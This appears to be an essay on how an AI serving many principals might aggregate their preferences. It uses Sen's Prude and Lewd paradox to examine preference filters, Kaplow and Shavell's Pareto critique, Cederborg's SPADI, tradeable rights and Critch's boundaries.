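The baseline has to stay fixed. Suppose an AI may make any change that benefits 99 people out of 100, and then treats the result as the new baseline. Each change gives 99 people $1 and costs the remaining person $199. After 100 changes, with a different person losing each time, each person has gained $99 and lost $199. All 100 are $100 poorer, even though each change benefited 99 of them.

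A single comparison prevents this, but it doesn't limit how much the remaining 1 percent can lose or determine which of the acceptable policies the AI should choose. Suppose one policy makes all 100 people a thousand times richer, and another does the same but bans the unpopular religion. Both pass the approximate test. If the AI then chooses the one nearly everyone prefers, it will impose the ban.

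## Leaving out preferences about other people

The ban on the unpopular religion has support only because the AI counts what 99 people want for the hundredth. If it counted only what people want for their own lives, the ban would hurt the believer and benefit nobody. A preference filter is a rule that excludes certain preferences, usually nosy ones, from the AI's calculation. It can resolve Sen's dilemma by preserving personal spheres and weakening the Pareto principle, since the AI may ignore a unanimous wish that depends on excluded preferences.

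Chang cites an example of Sen's in which a government can raise one person's utility at another's expense in two ways. It can tax the richer person to help the poorer one, or it can let the poorer one torture the richer one for pleasure. If both options produce the same utilities, an AI that considers only utilities has no reason to prefer the tax. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought such examples too fanciful to matter, because real bigots and sadists don't want these things strongly enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang replies that enough bigots can outweigh a few victims even if each bigot's feelings are mild, and that in a close decision, such as one about immigration, a little prejudice may decide the outcome.

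The filter has to remove nosy preferences completely, because giving them a small weight doesn't solve the problem. If the AI counts them at a hundredth of their strength, a hundred times as many nosy people have the same effect.

### Four filters

John Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, which he called antisocial, from his weighted sum. In his view, utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. He first kept kind preferences, including a preference for one's own family and friends, but later accepted Dworkin's broader exclusion, which leaves those out too.

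The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, which are for your own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant may want a law school to exclude black students because this improves his own chances (a personal preference), because he despises black people (an external one), or both. Dworkin leaves out all external preferences, kind ones included, so that nobody's prospects depend on how much others like them. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring part of what people want is itself a failure to treat them equally.

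Robert Goodin, a political theorist, calls the practice "laundering preferences". His filter removes any preference that conflicts with the group's reasons for consulting preferences, rather than following a fixed list. If the reason is that everyone's wishes deserve equal weight, for instance, the filter removes a Nazi's wish that Jewish people's wishes count for less.

Under Sen's conditional Pareto principle, a unanimous preference binds the group only if the people who hold it want it to count. You can dislike your neighbour's reading and still think that your dislike shouldn't influence what they read.

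### What happens to Prude and Lewd

To filter the two men's preferences, we have to divide their utilities into parts. Suppose Prude loses 1 if he reads the book and 2 if Lewd does, while Lewd gains 1 if he reads it and 2 if Prude does. The totals are the same as before.

| Option | Prude, all preferences | Prude, own reading only | Lewd, all preferences | Lewd, own reading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
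| Nobody reads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Prude reads | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Lewd reads | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Dworkin's filter leaves only the "own reading" columns. By those numbers, letting Lewd read is the only Pareto-optimal choice, and it respects both men's rights, so the conflict disappears. But by their full preferences, both men would rather that Prude read the book, and each is 1 worse off when the filtered AI lets Lewd read it instead.

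The result of Harsanyi's original filter depends on motives. If both men's feelings in Chang's version of the story count as antisocial, the outcome is the same as Dworkin's. In Suzumura's version neither man is malicious, so the filter removes nothing and the conflict remains.

Suppose only Lewd is spiteful. Removing his wish about Prude ends the unanimity, because his remaining preferences favour reading the book himself. Prude means well, so his wish about Lewd still counts. A robot that adds up the remaining utilities with equal weights gets 2 if nobody reads the book and 1 for each of the other options, so it locks the book away.

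Goodin's approach gives the same result as Dworkin's if the designers' reason for consulting the two men is that each knows best what he enjoys. If they have a different reason, the result could be different.

Under Sen's principle, only one of the men has to leave out his preference about what the other reads. If Lewd wants Prude to read the book but doesn't want that preference to count, the unanimous preference no longer binds the robot. The two rights still apply, and they favour letting Lewd read. Sen showed more generally that one person who always respects other people's rights, and wants that attitude to count, is enough to prevent the conflict. The robot can ask people which of their preferences should count, without judging their motives. But if both men want all their preferences to count, the contradiction returns, so a designer can't guarantee personal spheres this way.

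### Why a filter can hurt everyone

Kaplow and Shavell (1999), in *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, call any principle that gives weight to something besides well-being a notion of fairness. A filter is one, because it gives nosy preferences less weight than the people who hold them do. Kaplow and Shavell would expect a loss like Prude and Lewd's from any such principle.

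Their simplest argument assumes that everyone starts in the same position, with each driver as likely to injure someone as to be injured. Everyone then favours the accident law with the highest expected well-being, and expects to do worse under a different law chosen for its fairness. In their example, each person has a well-being of 100 under a rule that makes only careless drivers pay, and 90 under a rule that makes all injurers pay. An analyst thinks the first rule is fairer and adds 5 to its score for that. If legal costs then reduce well-being under the first rule from 100 to 88, the analyst still prefers it, by 93 to 90, although everyone would be better off under the second.

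If a coin toss decides who will be Prude and who will be Lewd, both people are in the same position before the toss. Each then has an expected value of 1.5 if Prude reads, 1 if nobody reads, and 0.5 if Lewd reads. The fully filtered robot has Lewd read, which is the option worth least to both of them before the toss.

Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, sketch an argument that doesn't need identical starting positions. Suppose two sets of laws are equally good for each person, but one is fairer, and everyone is then given a penny under the less fair laws. If fairness has any real weight, a penny won't outweigh it, so the analyst still chooses the fairer laws and leaves everyone a penny worse off. Their 2001 paper, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, gives the general result. They define well-being broadly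 enough to include people's feelings about each other.

### Chang's reply: filter only when people disagree

Chang's answer is to put the Pareto principle first, so the filter applies only when people disagree. Chang thinks this fits the filter's purpose, which is to keep anyone from having to make a sacrifice for someone else's spite. No one has to make that sacrifice when everybody gains.

Chang's robot ranks Prude reading above Lewd reading because both men prefer it. They disagree about whether Lewd reading is better than nobody reading, so the filter applies there and puts Lewd reading higher. The final order is Prude reads, Lewd reads, nobody reads, so the robot has Prude read the book. This satisfies the Pareto principle, but it does not protect a personal sphere when everyone, including its owner, prefers an outcome that goes against it. Those are the cases that produce Sen's conflict.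 The filter does help against a nosy majority, because the victim disagrees with the majority.

Kaplow and Shavell object that under this rule a gain of a penny each outweighs any amount of unfairness. Suppose the 99 people offer the believer money to accept the religious ban. If the money leaves the believer a penny better off, all 100 prefer the ban, and the AI imposes it. If it leaves the believer a penny worse off, the filter applies and the AI ignores the other 99 people's dislike. Chang thinks this jump is justified because the ban would make somebody lose out to other people's dislike only in the second case. That seems right, since we treat a sale quite differently from a theft even if the seller was only just willing to sell.

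The second objection is harder to answer. Suppose the robot can only give the book to Prude or lock it away. Lewd wants Prude to read it and Prude doesn't want to, but the filter counts only Prude's preference, so the robot locks the book away. If the robot could also give the book to Lewd, it would give it to Prude instead of locking it away. Adding an option that the robot doesn't choose has reversed its ranking of the other two, which Kaplow and Shavell call absurd. Chang (2000) replies in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* that Prude is willing to read the book only because Lewd otherwise would, so it matters whether Lewd can.

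This explains Prude's behaviour, but it also gives Lewd a way to influence the robot. If the book were in a language he didn't know, he could learn the language just to make the robot give the book to Prude. Kaplow and Shavell warn that people would waste effort on changing which options are possible. Chang answers that if Lewd could learn the language, his reading the book is already a possible option and the robot should take it into account. The robot then has to know everything that people could do, including things they will never do.

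In a later exchange, Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, accepted that extending their result to comparisons between societies requires further assumptions. They called this irrelevant to their purpose, because familiar ideas of fairness already use information besides utilities within a single society. A filter that leaves out preferences about other people also uses such information, so the designer of a shared AI still has to choose between a filter that sometimes makes everyone worse off and one that switches off when everyone agrees.

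### Love, conviction and a shared language

Kaplow and Shavell also doubt that anyone can say which preferences are external. If the term covers every preference about other people, it includes enjoying conversation, watching sport and loving your children. Their example is an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the fee alone but does perform because the singer also enjoys pleasing an audience. If the AI ignores that enjoyment, it will conclude that the singer should stay at home.

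Altruism causes the same trouble when it shapes what people want for themselves. Dworkin would exclude an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang points out that a planner who followed this rule would treat the ascetic's thrift as a mistake to correct, and would also try to reduce the time environmentalists spend on recycling. A robot that followed this rule might insist on giving Alice half a cake when she wants Bob to have it. Chang would therefore respect whatever people want for their own lives, even if the reason is moral or altruistic.

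Suppose the robot has one dose of medicine and two sick children, one with six devoted relatives and the other an orphan. Counting the relatives' wishes would favour the first child, although the orphan needs the medicine just as much. Dworkin's filter prevents this. But the filter works badly for babies, because a baby can't say whether it wants medicine, and if the robot also ignores the parents, nobody speaks for the baby. The designers would have to let parents represent a child without giving their love extra weight against other children.

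The filter can create a similar problem for anyone else who isn't a principal. Alice and Bob's neighbours matter to the robot only because Alice and Bob care about them. If the filter removes that concern along with the nosiness, nothing stops the robot from flooding the neighbours' garden to water Alice's roses. Harsanyi's original filter removes only malice, so Alice and Bob's kindness towards their neighbours still counts.

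Moral convictions are easier to divide into preferences about your own life and preferences about other people's, at least in theory. Chang would count your wish not to see pornography in the street, because it is about your own life, but would leave out your wish that other people not look at it in private, because that is about theirs. Chang thinks that giving weight to every popular conviction instead would turn the planner into a pollster who must carry out views the planner considers false.

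Dworkin's stricter rule may discard even Prude's wish not to read the book himself, if he avoids it only because of his moral views. The robot would then have no reason to spare him in a choice between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it. Chang's version keeps that wish, but it also has to keep less appealing ones. Bob's wish not to attend Alice's religious ceremonies concerns his own life, even if he has it because he despises her religion. A sadist's wish to enjoy watching someone suffer also concerns his own life, in a sense, and Kaplow and Shavell doubt that Chang's distinction can exclude it.

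A better test may be what a wish requires of other people. Bob can stay away from Alice's ceremonies without taking anything from her, whereas the sadist's wish requires a victim. But the designers can't apply this test until they know which matters belong to Alice, so they must define personal spheres before the filter.

I would least trust a simple line between preferences about one's own life and preferences about other people when it is applied to shared culture, because people's own lives then depend on what others do. Suppose 101 families speak a minority language. Each gains 1 by switching to a more widely spoken one and loses 0.02 for every other family that switches. An AI that ignores the loss will help every family switch, which leaves each of them worse off, at 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1. If the loss comes from having fewer people to talk to, it ought to count. If it comes from disapproval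 of families who abandon their heritage, Dworkin would ignore it. Many speakers would probably feel both and couldn't say how much of the 0.02 came from each.

### Who draws the line

A Pareto constraint was appealing partly because designers didn't have to decide whose interests mattered more. If they filter out preferences about other people, they have to decide which of a person's interests matter at all. Kaplow and Shavell ask who would make that choice, and by what criteria. For example, if two rival states shared an AI, each would probably regard the other's convictions as prejudices that should be filtered out.

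An AI that applies the filter also has to work out why people want things. Prude and Lewd make the same choices whether they are spiteful or kind, so the AI can't tell from their choices alone which preferences to exclude. It could ask, but people would learn which answers get their preferences counted. Bob might complain that Alice's hymns are too loud when he really minds that they are hymns, and the law school applicant can say he is thinking only of his own chances.

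Dworkin faced a version of this problem with voters, because a ballot doesn't separate personal preferences from external ones. He proposed protecting certain liberties, such as free expression and choice in sexual relations, where external preferences seemed likely to decide the vote. An AI could do the same with a published list of protected matters. People could read and dispute the list much more easily than a machine's guess about their motives.

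Ignoring a preference can even help its owner satisfy it. Kaplow and Shavell point out that if we don't count a sadist's pleasure in cruelty, he looks worse off than he is. Suppose Bob has a utility of 10 from ordinary pleasures and 10 from cruelty, and Alice has 15. An AI that ignores pleasure from cruelty and favours whoever has less will give the next cake to Bob, who can then trade it for another chance to be cruel.

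### Well-being as a second test

davidad wants an AI's plans to come close to improving everyone's life by their own lights, and also "from a depersonalized well-being perspective". This second standard, in *A list of core AI safety problems*, might seem to filter out the fanatic who resents other people's cake. With two new cakes each, he is better off if we measure well-being in cake, although by his own preferences he is 16 worse off.

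But davidad asks for both standards. The fanatic's objection still counts under the first, so adding the second can't remove it. The second standard could, however, protect people from their own willingness to accept too little. It might rule out the deal in which heretics agree to some torture in return for cake, if torture is a harm that cake can't make up for.

To keep the fanatic's objection to heretics from counting, the Pareto constraint would have to use well-being instead of preferences, and the definition of well-being would have to exclude his distress about heretics. Kaplow and Shavell's broad definition includes that distress. davidad doesn't specify a narrower definition or say whether preferences or well-being should take priority when they conflict.

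### Waiting for hostility to disappear

Some people hope that no filter will be necessary because extrapolation will remove hostile preferences by itself. Extrapolation would protect people from hatred that depends on false beliefs or bad reasoning. Harsanyi similarly defined a person's "true" preferences as those they would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a calm state of mind. He used these preferences in his theory but still excluded malice separately, which suggests that he didn't expect knowledge and reflection to remove it.

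Cederborg's essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* adds that ordinary people have to define the extrapolation before any wiser version of them exists. They could ask an extrapolated person, whom the essay calls Tim, to choose how the AI should combine everyone's wishes. But Cederborg argues that this choice isn't a technical problem with a correct answer that a clever Tim could find. Tim could sincerely choose parliamentary CEV, which gives fanatics power over the people they want to hurt.

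### A say over preferences about yourself

Cederborg's own requirement is that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. The essay calls this Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence, or SPADI, and illustrates it with a man called Dave who likes cracking his knuckles. Everybody else wants him to stop liking it, and an AI could change him without side effects. They all feel equally strongly, and nobody has any view about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, but one that satisfies SPADI will leave him alone.

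Cederborg accepts that the requirement is incompatible with simply doing what a group wants. A clever AI that wants to hurt Dave will look for ways around any rule protecting him, so the time to protect him is before it adopts that aim. Cederborg considers influence over the AI's aims necessary for safety but not sufficient.

Besides hostility, another danger comes from some proposals that rescale everyone's utilities to have the same variance before adding them up, which gives more weight to people with narrow preferences. Suppose there are a million options. Someone who values only one and is indifferent among the rest has a utility gap of about 1,000 between that option and the others. Someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half has a gap of only 2. The first person can outvote almost 500 people of the second kind, and this advantage grows with the number of options.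 If the favoured option includes hurting Dave, he has no defence unless he can keep that preference out of the sum.

Cederborg adds his requirement to parliamentary CEV and calls the result modified parliamentary CEV. The heretics can then refuse to let the AI adopt the fanatics' wish to punish them, so the fanatics lose the threat that gave them bargaining power. Cederborg thinks the same addition would fix davidad's proposal, in which fanatics can otherwise block every plan.

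Sen lets the person who holds a nosy preference decide whether it counts, whereas Cederborg gives a say to the person it is about. Cederborg's approach handles kind preferences better than Dworkin's filter does, because Dave can refuse his enemies' wishes about him and welcome his mother's. It helps a baby less, because a baby can't refuse or welcome anything.

Cederborg admits that the requirement is underspecified and has many borderline cases. It isn't clear whether "meaningful influence" means a veto or something weaker, or when a preference is about somebody. A wish that nobody crack their knuckles doesn't mention Dave, but it would change his life as much as one that named him. If Dave burns wood, his neighbour's wish for clean air is about both the neighbour's lungs and Dave's fire. And if Dave is violent, he shouldn't be able to stop the AI from adopting other people's wish that he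 not attack them.

With Prude and Lewd, it is clear enough which choices belong to whom. Suppose each man can have the robot ignore the other's wishes about his reading, and the robot adds up the remaining preferences with equal weights. If both men do this, the robot lets Lewd read. If neither does, it has Prude read, which both men prefer.

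## Letting principals trade or waive their rights

If Prude and Lewd both do better without their protections, they have a reason to give them up. People can give up most rights this way. You may spend tonight however you like, but you can also promise it to a friend or sell it to an employer. This way out of Sen's dilemma keeps the Pareto principle and counts every preference, including nosy ones, but it changes the idea of a right into something its owner can waive or trade.

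### Gibbard's waiver

Gibbard, who showed that wide rights can conflict with each other, proposed a rule of this kind in 1974. Suppose you have a right to x rather than y, and you insist on x. Other people then use their own rights, and everyone acts on any unanimous preference. Your right lapses if this would lead to a third option that you like no better than y.

With the single copy of the book, Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself. But if he refuses, Lewd can use his own right to read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude would have done better to read the book himself, so his right to refuse lapses.

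Lewd keeps his right. If he insists on reading rather than having nobody read, both men would prefer that Prude read instead. Prude's right could then lead from there to nobody reading, but Lewd rejected that option at the start, and Gibbard ignores chains that only lead back to it. So Lewd's right rules out nobody reading, unanimity rules out Lewd reading, and the robot has Prude read.

With two copies, each man has two rights, because he may decide about his own reading whatever the other does:

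| Right | What would follow if he used it | Does it lapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Prude may refuse to read when Lewd isn't reading | Lewd reads, which Prude likes less than being the only reader | yes |
| Prude may refuse to read when Lewd is reading | both prefer Prude as the only reader, and Prude likes that better than both reading | no |
| Lewd may read when Prude isn't reading | both prefer Prude as the only reader, and Lewd likes that better than neither reading | no |
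| Lewd may read when Prude is reading | Prude stops, which leaves Lewd as the only reader, and Lewd likes that less | yes |

The surviving rights rule out both men reading and neither reading, and unanimity rules out Lewd reading alone, so only Prude reads. Each man has lost one right and gained something he values more, so the result looks like a trade.

*Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni, 1976) accepts that Gibbard's version of rights is consistent with the Pareto principle and the rest of Sen's conditions. But nobody in the example has agreed to anything. A robot that follows the rule infers from Prude's preferences that he would be wise to give up his right, and then treats him as though he had. Most people would call that overriding a right, even if giving it up would be wise.

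### A contract between Prude and Lewd

The obvious repair is to ask them. Prude promises to read his copy, and Lewd promises to leave his own shut. With the utilities from the discussion of filters, measured from the point where neither reads, the two men face these choices (Prude's utility comes first):

| | Lewd doesn't read | Lewd reads |
|---|---|---|
| Prude doesn't read | 0 and 0 | −2 and 1 |
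| Prude reads | −1 and 2 | −3 and 3 |

Without a contract, Prude doesn't read his copy and Lewd reads his, which gives Prude a payoff of −2 and Lewd a payoff of 1. With the contract, their payoffs are −1 and 2, so each gains 1.

One of Sen's replies is that both men have a reason to break the deal. Once Lewd has put his book away, Prude gains 1 by not reading, and while Prude is reading, Lewd gains 1 by reading too. By itself this is a weak objection, since people have reasons to break most contracts, and a fine worth more than 1 would get both men to keep this one.

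Sen's next reply is that policing the contract would invade the private sphere it concerns. Prude could turn the pages without reading, so an inspector would have to watch him at home and perhaps test him on the book. A commenter under Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) makes a related point, that the state enforces contracts. The state therefore can't just record private bargains. It has to make some value judgements, and one of them is surely whether to police a contract like Prude's.

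Sen also denied that wanting an outcome is in itself a reason to bargain for it. Lewd may wish Prude would read the novel and still think Prude's reading is none of his business. One could answer that Lwed's real preference is then for Prude to read it freely, which no contract can deliver, so the contract isn't an improvement. That seems right for some people, but it concedes Sen's point, because a planner who sees only that both men rank one outcome above another can't tell whether they would want the deal. In *Rights*, Sen (1996) says the paradox should make us reconsider, among other things, how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity".

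### Rights as permitted actions

Nozick treats rights as permissions to act, and his account needs no planner. Economists call such an arrangement of permitted actions a game form, meaning the rules of a game without the players' preferences.

An example about shirts has the same pattern as Alice and Bob's walls, but it raises a further problem for Sen's definition. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, take it from *Individual Rights Revisited*. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one, and neither knows what the other wants. Their rankings, from best to worst, with the first person's shirt named first, are:

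Person 1: white–white, blue–blue, white–blue, blue–white

Person 2: white–blue, blue–white, white–white, blue–blue

If both cautiously choose the shirt whose worst result is least bad, both wear white. As with the walls, this violates a right under Sen's definition, here person 2's, although nobody interfered.

If both had been bold, each choosing the shirt that could lead to the best result, the outcome would have been white–blue. The preferences are the same in both cases, so a rule that goes from people's preferences to an outcome, as Sen describes social choice, can't represent a right that people exercise by choosing. *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) likewise argues that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading picture of liberty, and that his later defence of it fails.

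The newer account also has a gap, which Pattanaik and Xu illustrate with the right to practise your religion. Your employer may not fire you for practising it, but may fire you for other reasons. A list of permitted actions that contains only "fire" and "don't fire" omits the employer's motive, which distinguishes the two cases. An AI that enforced such rights would have to judge motives, as it would to apply Harsanyi's filter against malice.

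The more serious problem is still the prisoner's dilemma, in which Prude and Lewd's free choices leave them with −2 and 1. *Buchanan as Classical Liberal* makes the general point that people can always exercise rights of this kind, but the outcome may be one that nobody wants. *The Liberal Paradox* (1996) considers several close counterparts of Sen's theorem for rights defined in this way.

Yoshihara (2005), in *Recent Development in Game Theoretic Analysis of Libertarian Rights*, reports that some game forms meet a plausible standard of liberal rights and still have Pareto-efficient equilibria, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Suzumura and Yoshihara later gave conditions under which a society could choose such a game democratically.

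The game in which each man reads or doesn't read is not one of these, but it helps to let each man sign a form telling the robot to carry out the deal if the other signs too. A man who signs alone loses nothing, because the robot does nothing. If both sign, each gains 1. Both are as free as before, and they can reach the outcome they prefer. The form is a contract, though, and it works only if the robot can make Prude read.

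### An AI that finds and enforces the deals

A shared AI could be very good at helping its principals trade rights. In *Liberalism Forever*, a defense of markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, Goldstein and Salib expect that AI may make it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud, monitor compliance and commit credibly to contracts. They rely on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if bargaining costs nothing and everyone is well informed, people will bargain their way to an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start.

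This weakens Sen's point about broken promises, because the robot could take a deposit from each man and return it when he had kept his word, or enforce Lewd's half of the deal by declining to fetch his copy. But it strengthens the point about intrusion. The robot can enforce Prude's half only by watching his eyes as he reads, and because it can do this all day at no cost, it will watch him far more thoroughly than any inspector would. It could limit the damage by telling Lewd only whether Prude had finished, but Prude would still be reading under observation in his own home.

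Designers might let the AI enforce only promises it can check from outside a person's sphere. The robot could then hold Lewd to his half of the deal but not Prude to his. Lewd would expect Prude to leave the book on the shelf, so he wouldn't sign. The restriction would therefore put the two men back at −2 and 1.

Easier bargaining also makes consent more important. An AI that knew everyone's preferences could find thousands of deals in which people gave up small freedoms for small gains, and under Gibbard's rule it would impose them without asking. If it has to ask, some people will refuse to bargain over their neighbours' reading at all, as Sen expected, and the AI then can't guarantee a Pareto-optimal outcome. That seems acceptable, because a right protects people very little if a machine can waive it for them.

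### When lying about your wishes pays

Gibbard's rule takes away Prude's right because Lewd would otherwise read the book, so Lewd can override that right by lying about his tastes. Suppose Lewd finds novels dull. He would most like Prude to read the book, then for nobody to, and would least like to read it himself. If he says so, Prude keeps his right and can refuse knowing that Lewd won't read it either, so nobody does. If Lewd claims that he longs to read it, Prude loses his right and the robot has Prude read it, which is Lewd's first choice.

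Payments create similar temptations to lie, and which lie is profitable depends on who holds the right. Suppose Prude can pay Lewd in units of utility, and they split any gain equally. If Lewd is free to read the book, he gains 1 by reading it and Prude loses 2, so Prude pays him 1.5 to stop. A neighbour with no interest in the book can then also collect 1.5 by persuading Prude that he is about to read it and would enjoy it as much as Lewd. Pretending to be disgusted earns nothing here, because a nosy person has to pay.

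Now suppose Lewd needs everybody's permission to read, as he would under a strict rule that his reading must leave nobody worse off. Prude's objection is worth more than Lewd's pleasure, so Prude refuses. In a street without Prude, though, the rule lets a neighbour who doesn't care what Lewd reads profit by feigning a nosy preference. She can claim that his reading would make her worse off by 0.5, and charge him 0.75 for her consent.

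An AI that reads people well might catch those who lie about being disgusted, but it would have more trouble with those who cultivate disgust. If people can earn an income from disgust, some will dwell on their neighbours' habits until they really feel it. Parents might teach it to their children. Personal spheres remove that incentive but leave a smaller incentive to acquire tastes that other people will pay you not to indulge.

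People can also change each other's preferences. Perrier gives conditions for reaching a chosen efficient outcome through payments and trade. One is that, after the payments but before trading, nobody can change another person's preferences in a way that alters what that person would choose, unless the arrangement already allows for it. An AI that negotiated for Lewd could violate this condition by making Prude more anxious. If Prude came to lose 4 instead of 2 from Lewd's reading, Lewd's price would rise from 1.5 to 2.5, and the deal would still be a Pareto improvement by Prude's new preferences.

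### Rights that the poor would sell

Even honest bargains depend on what each person has to begin with. Suppose Alice has a whole cake, worth 30 to her, and Bob has none. Bob wants to attend a religious ceremony, which is worth 15 to him, and Alice would gain 12 if he stayed away. She offers him half the cake to miss the ceremony. Bob accepts, and both of them gain, because she loses only 10 by giving up the half and it is worth 20 to him.

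If each had started with half a cake, they would not have made a deal. Alice would value her half at 20, more than she would gain from Bob's absence, while Bob would value it at only 10, less than the ceremony. Bob is equally devout in both cases, but he sells his right only when he is hungry. Someone who could threaten to hurt him might get his right for even less.

Goldstein and Salib accept that an efficient market can produce bad distributions, which they would correct with taxes and transfers. In their view, the main question left about allocation under free bargaining is who starts with what. That is the right question in Bob's case, and giving him half a cake before any bargaining would protect his religion without restricting what he may sell.

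But equal shares don't deal with cases where one person's sale harms others. Suppose two applicants have equal chances of getting a job worth 10, so each expects 5. The employer would slightly prefer someone who never took religious holidays, which are worth 2 to each applicant. If one applicant offers to give up the holidays, that applicant gets the job, which is then worth 8. The other has to make the same offer to have any chance. Once both have made it, their chances are equal again, but each expects only 4. Both would be better off if neither could make the offer. Together they lose 2, so the offers also cause a net loss if the employer gains less than 2.

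One can argue against enforcing a voluntary contract without relying on the idea that some things are sacred. Kaushik Basu's *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) looks for general rules, within the Pareto framework, about when to override such contracts.

Some rights can't be traded because their owners would not sell them at any price. Perrier calls a right non-fungible if no amount of goods could make up exactly for a change in it, and proves that prices and payments alone can't deliver an outcome that depends on such a right. Somebody has to assign or protect it directly. An AI must therefore not assume that every freedom has a price. Bans on sale matter for rights like Bob's, which people would sell but perhaps shouldn't have to. They add little when the owner wouldn't sell at any price.

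Each ban brings back some of Sen's conflict. If Prude can't sell his right not to read, he and Lewd end up with the outcome they both like less. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) gives some reason to think this loss can be small. It considers rights that all members of a community agree to put in a constitution. These rights can also conflict with Pareto optimality, but if the drafters choose the protected actions well, conflicts are unlikely and the losses small. Religious practice would probably be a good choice, because most people care much more about practising their own religion than about stopping others from practising theirs.

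### Critch's boundaries

People can trade rights only once it is settled who holds them. In a series of essays from 2022, Critch argues that utility theory lacks a concept of boundaries. A boundary, such as a cell membrane, a fence or a national border, separates a living system from its surroundings, and outsiders can recognise it as well as the system itself can. Critch thinks respect for boundaries could help determine the parties' fallback if they fail to reach a bargain, which theories such as Nash's take as given.

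If Prude and Lewd each have a copy, the fallback would be that each decides whether to read his own. They could then agree on something better, and neither could demand anything in return for leaving the other alone. Cederborg's fanatics would also lose their bargaining advantage, because torturing heretics crosses the heretics' boundaries and so can't be the fallback.

The idea also separates two kinds of effect that a Pareto constraint treats alike. Smoke from a neighbour's fire gets into your lungs, while Lewd's reading affects Prude only through what Prude knows or imagines about it. An AI that looked at what physically crosses a boundary could limit the smoke and leave the reading alone, without guessing at anybody's motives.

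The main objection is that many of the things people quarrel over have no natural boundaries. A single copy of the book lies outside both men's boundaries, so those boundaries don't show whose it is. Alice's hymns cross Bob's boundary, but so does an argument that changes his mind, and few people would want an AI to block both. The families who give up a minority language cross nobody's boundary, yet each leaves the others with fewer people to speak it with.

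Who pays whom also depends on where the line between the principals' rights is drawn. Bob has to pay Alice for quiet if she has the right to sing, but she has to pay him for permission to sing if he has the right to quiet. The easier an AI makes bargaining, the more the outcome depends on where the line starts, so the harder the principals will fight over it. Two states that shared an AI could spend years arguing over whether a broadcast across the border was one side's speech or an intrusion on the other. A Pareto constraint can't settle the dispute, because moving the line in either direction makes one of them worse off.
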